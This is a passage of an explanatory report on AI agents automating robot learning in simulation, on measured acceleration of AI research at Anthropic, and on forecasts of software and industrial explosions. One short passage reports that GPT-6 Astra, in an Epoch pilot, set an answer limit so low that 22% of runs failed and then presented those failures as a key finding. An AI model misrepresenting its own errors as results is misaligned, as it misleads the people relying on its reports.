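Practice on real robot arms takes hours and wears the arms out. GaP and RESET move the practice into a simulator and use the real robot mainly to test the result.

In GaP, a robot program is a graph. Each node does one job, such as finding an object in an image or planning a movement, and the links between nodes determine where the results go and what happens next. Agents build the graph from a library of 51 skills. They run it in simulation on many variations of the task, look for the node that caused each failure and change that node. The system rejects any change that lowers the success rate or the speed on 100 new variations.

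In one task, making popcorn, the robot turns on a stove, puts a pan on it and later turns the stove off. The agents' first graph handled the stove's knob but usually failed to pick up the pan, and succeeded 33% of the time. In the first few rounds, the simulator showed that the gripper wasn't touching the pan, so the agents changed the grasping skill. They worked out that the robot should hold the pan by its handle and changed the instructions for finding it. Because the new grip altered the pan's position in the hand, they spent the remaining rounds correcting where the robot put it down. Success rose to 94% in simulation, and a real arm made popcorn in 18 of 20 trials. The whole process took at most two and a half hours.

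In a simulated industrial job, two robot arms had to lift a crate, flip it and put it on a washing machine. The agents' graph succeeded in 143 of 150 trials and an expert's in 148. Agents can do much of the engineering that makes such jobs expensive to automate, but people provided the skills, the 3D models of the objects and the range of positions in which the objects could appear. When Chen and colleagues removed the graph structure and had a single model write ordinary code, the success rate fell to zero. They used a small, inexpensive model, and a stronger one might have done better.

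RESET needs less preparation, because one successful demonstration on a real robot serves three purposes. Its first frame, recorded with a depth camera, shows which objects to build in the simulator and where to put them. Its last frame defines success, for example that the apple is in the bowl. Replaying the recorded movements in the simulator tests the rebuilt scene. If the simulated gripper misses the object, something in the scene is wrong.

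GPT-6 Astra built the objects, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the robot's program and revised it after each round of practice. On eight tasks, such as stacking cups and opening a drawer, the first programs succeeded in 27% of new simulated layouts and the final ones in 97%. Sun and colleagues then ran the final programs unchanged on real robots.

| Robot | Own demonstrations | Successes on the real robot |
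|---|---|---|
| xTrainer, two arms | One per task | 73 of 80 |
| Franka, two arms | None | 76 of 80 |
| ARX LIFT2, two arms on a lift | None | 61 of 80 |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | None | 13 of 40 |

Three of the robots had no demonstrations of their own. Agents wrote or adapted programs for each of them by practising in the same simulated worlds. The humanoid succeeded 84% of the time in simulation but did much worse on the same four tasks in reality. Its body shifts whenever its arms move, and its program didn't correct for that.

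The rebuilt worlds contained errors, and Sun and colleagues added more on purpose to find out which ones mattered. Most did little harm, because the agents learned to base each movement on what the cameras detected. But practice with a simulated table that was 2 cm too low produced a poor cup-stacking program. The first program happened to release the cups at the right height for that world and succeeded 98% of the time there, so the agent found almost nothing to fix. In the correct world, the resulting program succeeded only 18% to 20% of the time, compared with 96% for a program developed through practice there. Replaying the demonstration exposed the low table in every task and caught 13 of the 16 geometric errors that broke a skill.

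Replaying the movements caught none of the errors in mass or friction, because the replay looked almost the same whatever their values. Sun and colleagues therefore varied both during practice. This raised the success rate from 10% to 100% when a mug and a box were made three times as heavy, but the rate stayed at zero when a drawer was.

Goldberg's group had the same problem on a real robot. In an experiment Lorica describes, the robot had to clean ink from a metal bar. A general-purpose model recreated the scene in a physics engine from a short clip of a robot doing this with a sponge. Agents then used the simulation to improve the wiping program before they ran it on the robot. In one trial, the robot pushed the bar over because the clip, like the earlier video of a sliding bar, gave the model no reliable way to infer the bar's mass.

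However, the failed trial itself contains information. The earlier tipping formula, F = mgw/(2h), also gives the mass of the heaviest bar that a push of F can topple:

m = 2Fh/(gw)

In the earlier example, with a push of 1 newton at a height of 20 cm against a base 6 cm wide, this comes to about 0.68 kg. If the bar falls, it must weigh less than that. An agent that recorded the force could put this limit into its simulator, practise again with lighter bars and arrive at a gentler push. Being able to learn from a failed push and try again matters more to the claim than getting the simulation right from the video, provided the bar survives the fall and someone or something stands it up again.

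### Testing the claim premise by premise

To build their own robot-learning systems, AI agents must have the engineering skill, get access to hardware, verify results reliably and run enough physical trials. What they learn must also transfer beyond the practised task. The evidence that they meet these conditions is strongest for engineering skill and weakest for transfer.

Agents can now do engineering work well beyond writing short programs. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes how Claude ran more than 70 experiments to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk on rough ground. A person set broad goals, and Claude edited the code, started and stopped the runs and decided what to try next. When the simulator kept freezing, Claude ruled out several explanations and traced the problem to terrain with boxes and stairs. It also found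 useful reward terms in published code and added them, at first with penalties so severe that the robot stopped walking. The best policy, tested only in simulation, followed speed commands with an average error of 0.263, and 97% of its runs lasted the full time. The reward rose from about 7 to 116, but that is a poor measure of progress because Claude kept changing how it was calculated.

Access to hardware depends more on people's decisions than on the model's ability. Every experiment here used robots that someone had bought, installed and agreed to let an agent control. ENPIRE's stations used standard arms and ordinary computers, so the main obstacles at that scale are money and permission. At a much larger scale, factories and robot production limit access. Anthropic rightly distinguishes controlling existing hardware from designing and building new hardware.

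Companies that already operate robots can give agents access to them straight away. Ambi Robotics counts more than 250,000 hours of operation and 150 million packages sorted by its robots. Lorica reports that Ambi had agents analyse 500 events from its production robots, and that the agents developed three possible fixes in about ten hours. Ambi then tested all three in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two reduced the number of packages sorted per hour. The third raised it by 4.2, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its US fleet.

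Ambi's totals work out to an average of about 600 packages an hour. If the test machines worked at that rate, the gain was around 0.7%, which is small for one robot but valuable across a fleet. The two wrong ideas did little harm because the company tested ideas before adopting them. The agents' analysis took ten hours and the test took ten days, so an agent that worked ten times faster would have shortened the whole project by less than 4%.

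Reliable verification is a harder condition to meet. SEAR's faulty verifier counted hundreds of failures as successes because it had learned from too few examples of failure. A criterion can also be accurate but too loose. In a RESET task that required standing a carton upright on a box, the criterion checked only that the carton was on the box, so a program that knocked it flat scored 100%. This was the only one of the eight tasks in which human review changed the criterion. ENPIRE's agents began with examples that people had labelled. In all of these cases, a small amount of human judgement helped a lot, but nobody has shown that agents can do without it on new tasks.

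Even a perfect verifier leaves the problem of noise, which Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, studied in simulation. In one campaign, an automated loop spent 27 rounds trying to improve a robot policy. The best version scored 63% over 100 attempts, but averaged only 56.5% over 1,200. For a policy with a true success rate p, the standard error of a score from n attempts is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.565 × 0.435/100) ≈ 0.05

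or about 5 percentage points. The highest of 27 such scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, even if none of the versions is any better than the others. That is 10 points, and Yu's own simulation of the campaign gives 9.8. The loop had recorded a lucky score as progress, and none of its later ideas beat it.

Yu also compared ways of choosing among eight checkpoints, which are versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The loop could test them on five tasks, and its choice was then scored on five others. A person who took the last checkpoint would have scored 60.0%. The loop's choices averaged between 50.0% and 53.9%, depending on how much evidence it required before replacing one checkpoint with another. The strictest rule wrongly promoted a checkpoint only about once in 1,000 runs, but it did worst overall because it also rejected real improvements.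 The comparison shows that an agent can run a careful, well-documented process and still choose badly. However, it covers a single training run in which the last checkpoint was the best, so the person's rule could not have done better. A policy that got worse late in training would probably reverse the result.

More attempts reduce the noise, but robots make them slowly. Cutting the standard error from 5 points to 1 takes about 2,500 attempts, or 41 hours on one arm at an attempt a minute. An agent needs far fewer to detect a jump from 20% to 90%, like those in the early stages of ENPIRE's tasks. When tasks last a minute or so and the parts survive a fall, an agent can clearly run enough physical trials to learn a useful skill. Detecting small improvements to an already reliable policy takes many more trials.

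Simulation reduces the number of physical trials needed. RESET used 100 to 320 simulated attempts for each task and robot, with no practice on the real machine. When Sun and colleagues recreated the xTrainer's 80 real trials in the simulator, the simulated outcome matched the real one 95% of the time. Researchers can also do much of the testing in a simulator this accurate, at least for rigid objects and arms on a fixed base.

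What agents learn transfers mostly to the same task in a new arrangement. In *EmbodiedEvo*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) let GPT-6 Astra practise a set of simulated tasks, each in one scene, and save code and notes. New sessions of the model then attempted the same tasks in new scenes. The saved material raised the success rate from 8.5% to 30.2%. Without it, the model had to rediscover basic operations each time. In a game of tic-tac-toe, for example, it used a third of its permitted actions before picking up a ring. Inserting objects precisely and handling liquids remained difficult even with the notes.

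*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's success rate on six hard tasks with real robot arms was 80.0% without a saved skill and 88.3% with one saved from the same task. The difference is five successes in 60 trials and could be chance. A volunteer, not the agent, judged whether each trial had succeeded. In simulation, with a skill saved from a different task, first-attempt success rose from 30% to 44% for GPT-5.6 Sol but fell from 60% to 56% for Claude Opus 5.

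Transfer between related tasks and between robots looks somewhat better. ENPIRE's agents wrote a summary of what they learned from inserting pins, and agents that started with this summary reached a high success rate on the graphics card task. In RESET, agents could reuse nearly all of the xTrainer's code for the Franka arms, which are built similarly, but had to write 87% of the humanoid's skills from scratch. The simulated world and the definition of success carried over to every robot.

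Narrow transfer would be less of a limitation if agents could set up practice for each new task with little compute and human time. RESET used about 30 million tokens per task and robot, so 1,000 tasks on one robot would take about 30 billion tokens and 1,000 demonstrations. If each demonstration took five minutes, one person could record them all in about two weeks. But RESET doesn't yet work for cloth or throwing, and a person would still have to check the definition of success for each task.

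## Whether AI can keep improving on digital work alone

An agent improving a robot policy eventually has to wait for a real robot arm to move, but AI research rarely involves such a wait. Researchers read papers, write code, train models on a cluster of chips and study the results, and AI agents can do all of this without handling physical objects.

Some researchers argue that AI progress can accelerate without robots because AI research is mostly digital, AI can do a growing share of it, and the better AI that results can do the next round faster. Eth and Davidson (2025) develop this argument in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper for Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that once AI systems can automate AI research, the feedback could produce extremely fast progress even without more chips, which they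 call a software intelligence explosion.

### When feedback speeds progress up

Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it may also use up one of the easier ideas. A model from growth economics shows which effect wins:

dS/dt = c·R^λ·S^(1−β)

S is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work a model does on a given chip, and dS/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 0.8, doubling the effort makes research only 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8), because some researchers duplicate each other's work. In the ENPIRE experiments, eight robot stations learned a block-pushing task about 2.5 times as fast as one station, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.44. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvement gets as the software gets better.

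Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, c·R^λ·S^(−β). If R stays the same, this rate falls as S rises. AI companies have avoided such a slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software that is twice as good lets those chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

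| Doubling of software quality | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |

In the left-hand case, the doublings shorten so quickly that software quality would become infinite after about 64 months. That can't happen, because any chip can do only so much useful work, however good the software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore also estimate how far software is from its limits and how much full automation would speed up research at the start. They think it about 60% likely that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

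In the right-hand case, AI keeps improving but ever more slowly, though automation could still bring a large initial speed-up. Full automation of AI research therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, and the ratio of λ to β matters a great deal. Eth and Davidson conclude from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The evidence is thin because researchers, chips and software all grew over the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

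### Computing power and experiments

A serious objection to the assumption that R grows in step with S is that AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, electricity and time. A million brilliant agents sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

We can add this to the model by splitting research effort into thinking, L, and experiments, K, and letting R = √(L × K). If better software doubles the thinking but the number of experiments stays fixed, R rises by a factor of only 1.41. In the left-hand case of the table, this halves the effective λ from 0.8 to 0.4. That is below β, so progress slows down instead of exploding.

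Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. In this example, the chips need to run only 19% more experiments each time software quality doubles for growth to accelerate again. The reply works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but it is weaker for ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest models, because developers tend to use more efficient training to build bigger models.

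The same applies to the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. An algorithm that is twice as efficient can cut a four-month training run to two months, but only if the company uses the gain to finish sooner. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training instead of starting over.

The computing capacity that the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Existing factories make the chips with human workers and specialised machines, so AI doesn't need general-purpose robots to get more of them. But it does depend on those factories, and software cannot expand them quickly. Anthropic has described a scenario of full self-improvement in which computing power alone limits the pace, as The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports.

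### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A research project might take 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, coding and analysis and 10 on a training run. If AI did the reading, coding and analysis 50 times as fast, that work would take 1.8 days. The whole project would then take 11.8 days, making it about 8.5 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the training run would still take 10 days, so the project could be at most 10 times as fast.

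The law's limit holds only if the remaining work stays the same. If better algorithms also cut the training run to 5 days, the project takes 6.8 days and the speed-up rises to 14.7. Researchers can also change the project, for example by replacing one long run with several short ones. Even with a limit of 10, progress could be fast, since a decade of research would take 14 months at 8.5 times the old pace.

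The law also explains why large gains in coding may not bring equally large gains in research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise the total amount of code only up to a fixed limit. If that other work originally took half of everyone's time, the limit would be twice the original amount. A company whose code output grows far more than this has either loosened the bottleneck or produced a lot of code that isn't worth much.

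### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until recently, the argument rested on such models and on what AI companies chose to disclose. In August 2026, METR's staff began 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic, where they had access to internal data and held about 15 interviews with employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

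The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the ratio was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

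METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. This is good evidence for the second and third steps of the argument, that AI can do research and that this speeds up the next round. It isn't evidence of an explosion on a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout.

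The index also has weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index may exaggerate the real improvement and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

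Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20%, although the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. A repeat with newer tools gave no reliable answer, partly because many developers refused to do tasks without AI.

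The two figures for Anthropic can still both be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would double the overall pace.

METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

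### Claude's share of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90% of Anthropic's research was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

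The index measures who does the work but gives little information about how much faster the work goes. If Claude had led 26% of the work at infinite speed and the rest had not changed, the overall speed-up would be only 1.35 times, by Amdahl's law. Most of the doubling that METR estimated would therefore have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the much larger share of work that people and Claude do together. This fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

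Anthropic made its estimate by having its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably too steep to be an artefact of the ratings, but the exact share is less reliable.

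Leading a task also differs from choosing which task is worth doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Researchers spend much of their day making these choices, which could become the slowest step once coding is fast.

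### Epoch AI's test of real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested this kind of judgement on tasks from its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

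Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models' work on each of these tasks would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automated laboratory that made this mistake would waste computing power on the wrong follow-up, much as SEAR's faulty verifier wasted hundreds of grasps.

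In November, Kelly Hong repeated the test with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

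If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, which is very fast. But the tie on the index shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in research ability. Epoch's results are evidence against the idea that current models could run a research programme unsupervised. They don't contradict METR's results, because an assistant whose work needs correcting can still save its user a lot of time.

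In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in everyday work than benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so Anthropic could be an exception.

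### Where a computer can check the answer

Faster AI research doesn't speed up every field equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. A program can check some answers in seconds, but checking others requires a clinical trial, which takes far longer.

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production when everything else stays the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks the same about intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots don't help much if it has run out of planes. Extra intelligence may likewise be of little use when something else is scarce.

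He lists several things that can be scarce. Experiments on cells and animals take time because cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some fields lack data, such as particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but few new measurements. Some systems are chaotic, so they are hard for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow things down, and physics sets limits that no one can get around. The next table applies this idea to several fields.

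| Field | How people or programs check a result | What limits the pace if thinking is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program checks each step of the proof | Computing power, choosing good problems |
| Software | Automated tests, then use by real people | Computing power, unclear requirements |
| AI research | Training a model and testing it | Chips, the length of training runs |
| Robotics | Simulation, then trials on real machines | Robots, sensors, resets |
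| Medicine | Laboratory experiments, then trials on patients | Growth of cells, recruitment, length of trials |

By the report's earlier definition, the first three are largely digital, but they need different amounts of computation. A computer can check most proofs quickly, while testing an idea about how to train large models may take thousands of chips for weeks. Results in mathematics are therefore only weak evidence about how fast AI research will go.

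Amodei argues that intelligence can find ways around some of these limits, for example by designing an experiment that uses cells in a dish instead of live animals, or a better instrument for collecting data. He guessed that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. The remaining delay comes largely from experiments and trials. The estimate is speculative, and Amodei has an interest in optimism as the head of an AI company, but his reasoning shows why a field that depends on physical work can still speed up a great deal.

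### Shorter and longer forecasts

METR's report led some forecasters to expect very rapid change. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's own data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

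If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring as much progress as six years at the old rate. If the speedup compounds, doubling each year to 4 and then 8 times the old rate, they will bring as much as 14. One year of faster progress at one company is not enough evidence to tell which path AI is on.

Ege Erdil, whose argument about Moravec's paradox appeared earlier, expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

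Erdil's reasons, given in earlier essays and interviews, start with computing power. Erdil argues that better algorithms have come partly from running ever larger experiments, so adding many more AI researchers without matching growth in chips would achieve much less than their number suggests. In the terms used above, K matters as much as L. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude since the start of deep learning, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long without taking up too much of the economy. Erdil also thinks that AI still lacks several abilities that people use at work without noticing, and that finding each one may take another large increase in computing power.

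A median of 2040 for full automation is compatible with very fast progress in digital work before then, because full automation includes physical jobs. The real disagreement with Cotra and Todd is over an explosion before 2029, which Erdil considers unlikely. METR's finding is some evidence against Erdil's view, since AI seems to have sped up research without faster growth in training compute. But Erdil's argument only requires training compute to keep growing, and it did. The clearest test would come if the supply of chips levelled off while AI kept taking over more of the research.

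## How fast AI could expand physical capacity

More chips require more factories, and factories require machines, buildings and electricity. If AI progress comes to depend on these, its pace will depend on how quickly the physical economy can grow. AI might also speed up that growth.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, that AI could dramatically expand physical capacity. They describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this loop to start later than the acceleration in software and to run more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but building millions of units of a new robot would take years.

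### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

In the first of the paper's three stages, AI directs human labour. People still do the physical work, but AI systems plan and coordinate it and advise each worker, for example through a phone with a camera and microphone. This stage needs no progress in robotics, but it assumes that AI can manage physical work better than people can, and that workers and employers will accept such close direction.

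Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold. Advice from AI might double what each worker produces, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning might triple the output of firms, since the top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. The number of manual workers might also double as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying 2, 3 and 2 gives 12, or roughly 10.

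The estimate may count some gains twice, because productive firms tend to employ productive workers. The extra workers would also need tools and somewhere to work. And the gain happens only once, because after a tenfold rise, which is a little over three doublings, people can't work much more efficiently.

For growth to continue, machines have to replace the workers too. The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more robots. The factories together must be able to make every machine they use, but no single robot has to copy itself. This stage assumes complete or very nearly complete automation, because if people still had to do 5% of the work, a workforce of fixed size would limit output to 20 times what it could produce alone, however many robots there were.

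The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can replicate faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time for machines. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world*. Living things show that fast replication is physically possible, but fruit flies can't build chip factories, and nobody has made a tiny machine that can. This stage is much more speculative than the other two.

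### Acting through people

The first stage is especially relevant to AI that has learned without a body, because it can get physical work done by asking people to do it. It can send a written order to a commercial laboratory, whose technicians run the experiment and return the data as a file. It can also commission a part from a machine shop, or tell a worker on a video call which cable to check. The AI does only digital work in each case, though someone has to approve the spending and the people involved have to agree.

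Hiring skilled people also avoids much of the problem of tacit skill. The novices in the 2025 biology trial gained little measurable benefit from AI advice, but technicians in a commercial laboratory already know how to do the work.

So far, the measured gains from AI direction are far below tenfold. In Anthropic's 2025 robot-dog experiment, the team with Claude worked about twice as fast as the team without it on the tasks both finished. The successful fix that agents proposed for Ambi Robotics' package-sorting robots raised output by roughly 0.7%.

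The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the machinery maker John Deere and directly with farmers on AI recommendations for applying pesticide. They give no results, but they see the project as a sign that AI companies have to help customers put AI to use.

None of these cases tests the tenfold estimate directly, because it assumes more capable AI that reaches workers throughout the economy.

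### What sets the doubling time

The doubling time is how long a quantity, such as the number of robots, takes to become twice as large. If there are N₀ robots at the start and the number doubles every T years, then after t years there are:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply the number by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A thousandfold increase therefore takes ten years if each doubling takes one year, and fifty years if each takes five.

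Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the first doublings of physical capacity would take about a year each. They assume today's physical technology, but with abundant AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Their preferred method compares the value of what factories produce with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturing produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment hold. They expect better management by AI to shorten this by a factor of two to four. The calculation leaves out labour costs, but they think running factories day and night would more than make up for this.

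We can extend the calculation to show what the result depends on. Let v be the value that each dollar of capital (buildings, machines and robots) produces in a year. Let s be the share of that output that goes into new capital, and w the share of existing capital that wears out each year. Then:

T = ln 2 / (s × v − w)

The table starts from the US figure of $0.48 per dollar of capital. The other inputs are illustrative. In the last row, new capital takes a year to build, so each year's additions come from the smaller stock of machines that existed a year earlier.

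| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Share that goes into new capital | Capital that wears out each year | Construction time | Doubling time | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.48 | 100% | 10% | None | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| $0.48 | 50% | 10% | None | 4.9 years | 49 years |
| $0.48 | 100% | 33% | None | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| $0.96 | 100% | 10% | None | 0.8 years | 8 years |
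| $0.96 | 100% | 10% | 1 year | 1.4 years | 14 years |

Small changes in the assumptions can lengthen the doubling time from about two years to about five. An economy that also has to produce food, homes and cars can't put all its output into new machines. Robots that wear out after three years have to spend much of that time building their own replacements. Construction time matters more as everything else speeds up. New factories usually take one to two years to build, although companies have finished some very ambitious ones in less than a year.

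Energy is a more distant limit, at least for running the robots. If a robot used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, a billion robots would need 100 gigawatts, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion such robots. Making the robots and building the power stations to run them would take more energy and time.

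They also doubt that a lack of raw materials will stop growth, because past economies responded to shortages by using less, finding substitutes and improving mining. This is a good reason to doubt a permanent limit, but those economies grew by a few per cent a year and often had decades to adjust. Doubling the number of robots takes about as much material as the existing robots contain, unless new designs use less. At one doubling a year, even a temporary shortage could cause a long delay.

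On the other hand, growth could speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Drawing on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three six months each and so on, a thousandfold increase would take about 5.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant one doubling a year. They found no trustworthy data for robots, and they warn that a machine or part whose cost falls more slowly could hold back the rest.

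### Robot numbers, prices and uses

The world's stock of robots is growing much more slowly than the fast scenarios require. Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the number would double about every eight years and take about 80 years to grow a thousandfold. Doubling the number in one year while replacing old machines would require factories to install nearly nine times as many robots as they did in 2025.

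Most of these machines do a narrow range of jobs. The robot-factory stage would probably rely on more flexible machines at first, including many humanoids, because most existing equipment was designed for human workers. The federation counted humanoids for the first time this year, and The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) compares its count with a forecast from Bank of America. OODA Loop's *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations* reports that Counterpoint Research counted more than twice as many as the federation. The counts differ partly because the federation leaves out consumer and military humanoids.

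| Type of robot | Number in 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, newly installed | More than 600,000 | 655,000 in 2026, 806,000 in 2029 |
| Professional service robots, shipped | Almost 250,000 | Not given |
| Humanoids sold, federation's count | About 7,000 | 90,000 in 2026, 1.2 million by 2030 (Bank of America) |
| Humanoids installed, Counterpoint's count | 16,000 | More than 100,000 by 2027 |

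Bank of America's forecast implies that humanoid sales will double about every 13 months from 2026 to 2030, close to the pace of the fast scenario. But popular new products often grow quickly from a small base. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. None of those products helped build more of itself, so rapid growth in humanoid sales wouldn't show that a loop of robots building robots had begun.

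Prices are already lower than the fast scenario assumes. The Chinese company Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025 and shipped more than 5,500 of them, or about 158,000 yuan ($23,000) each, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Sales also rose very suddenly. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives a total of 5,632 for 2023 to 2025, so Unitree sold no more than about 130 in 2023 and 2024 combined.

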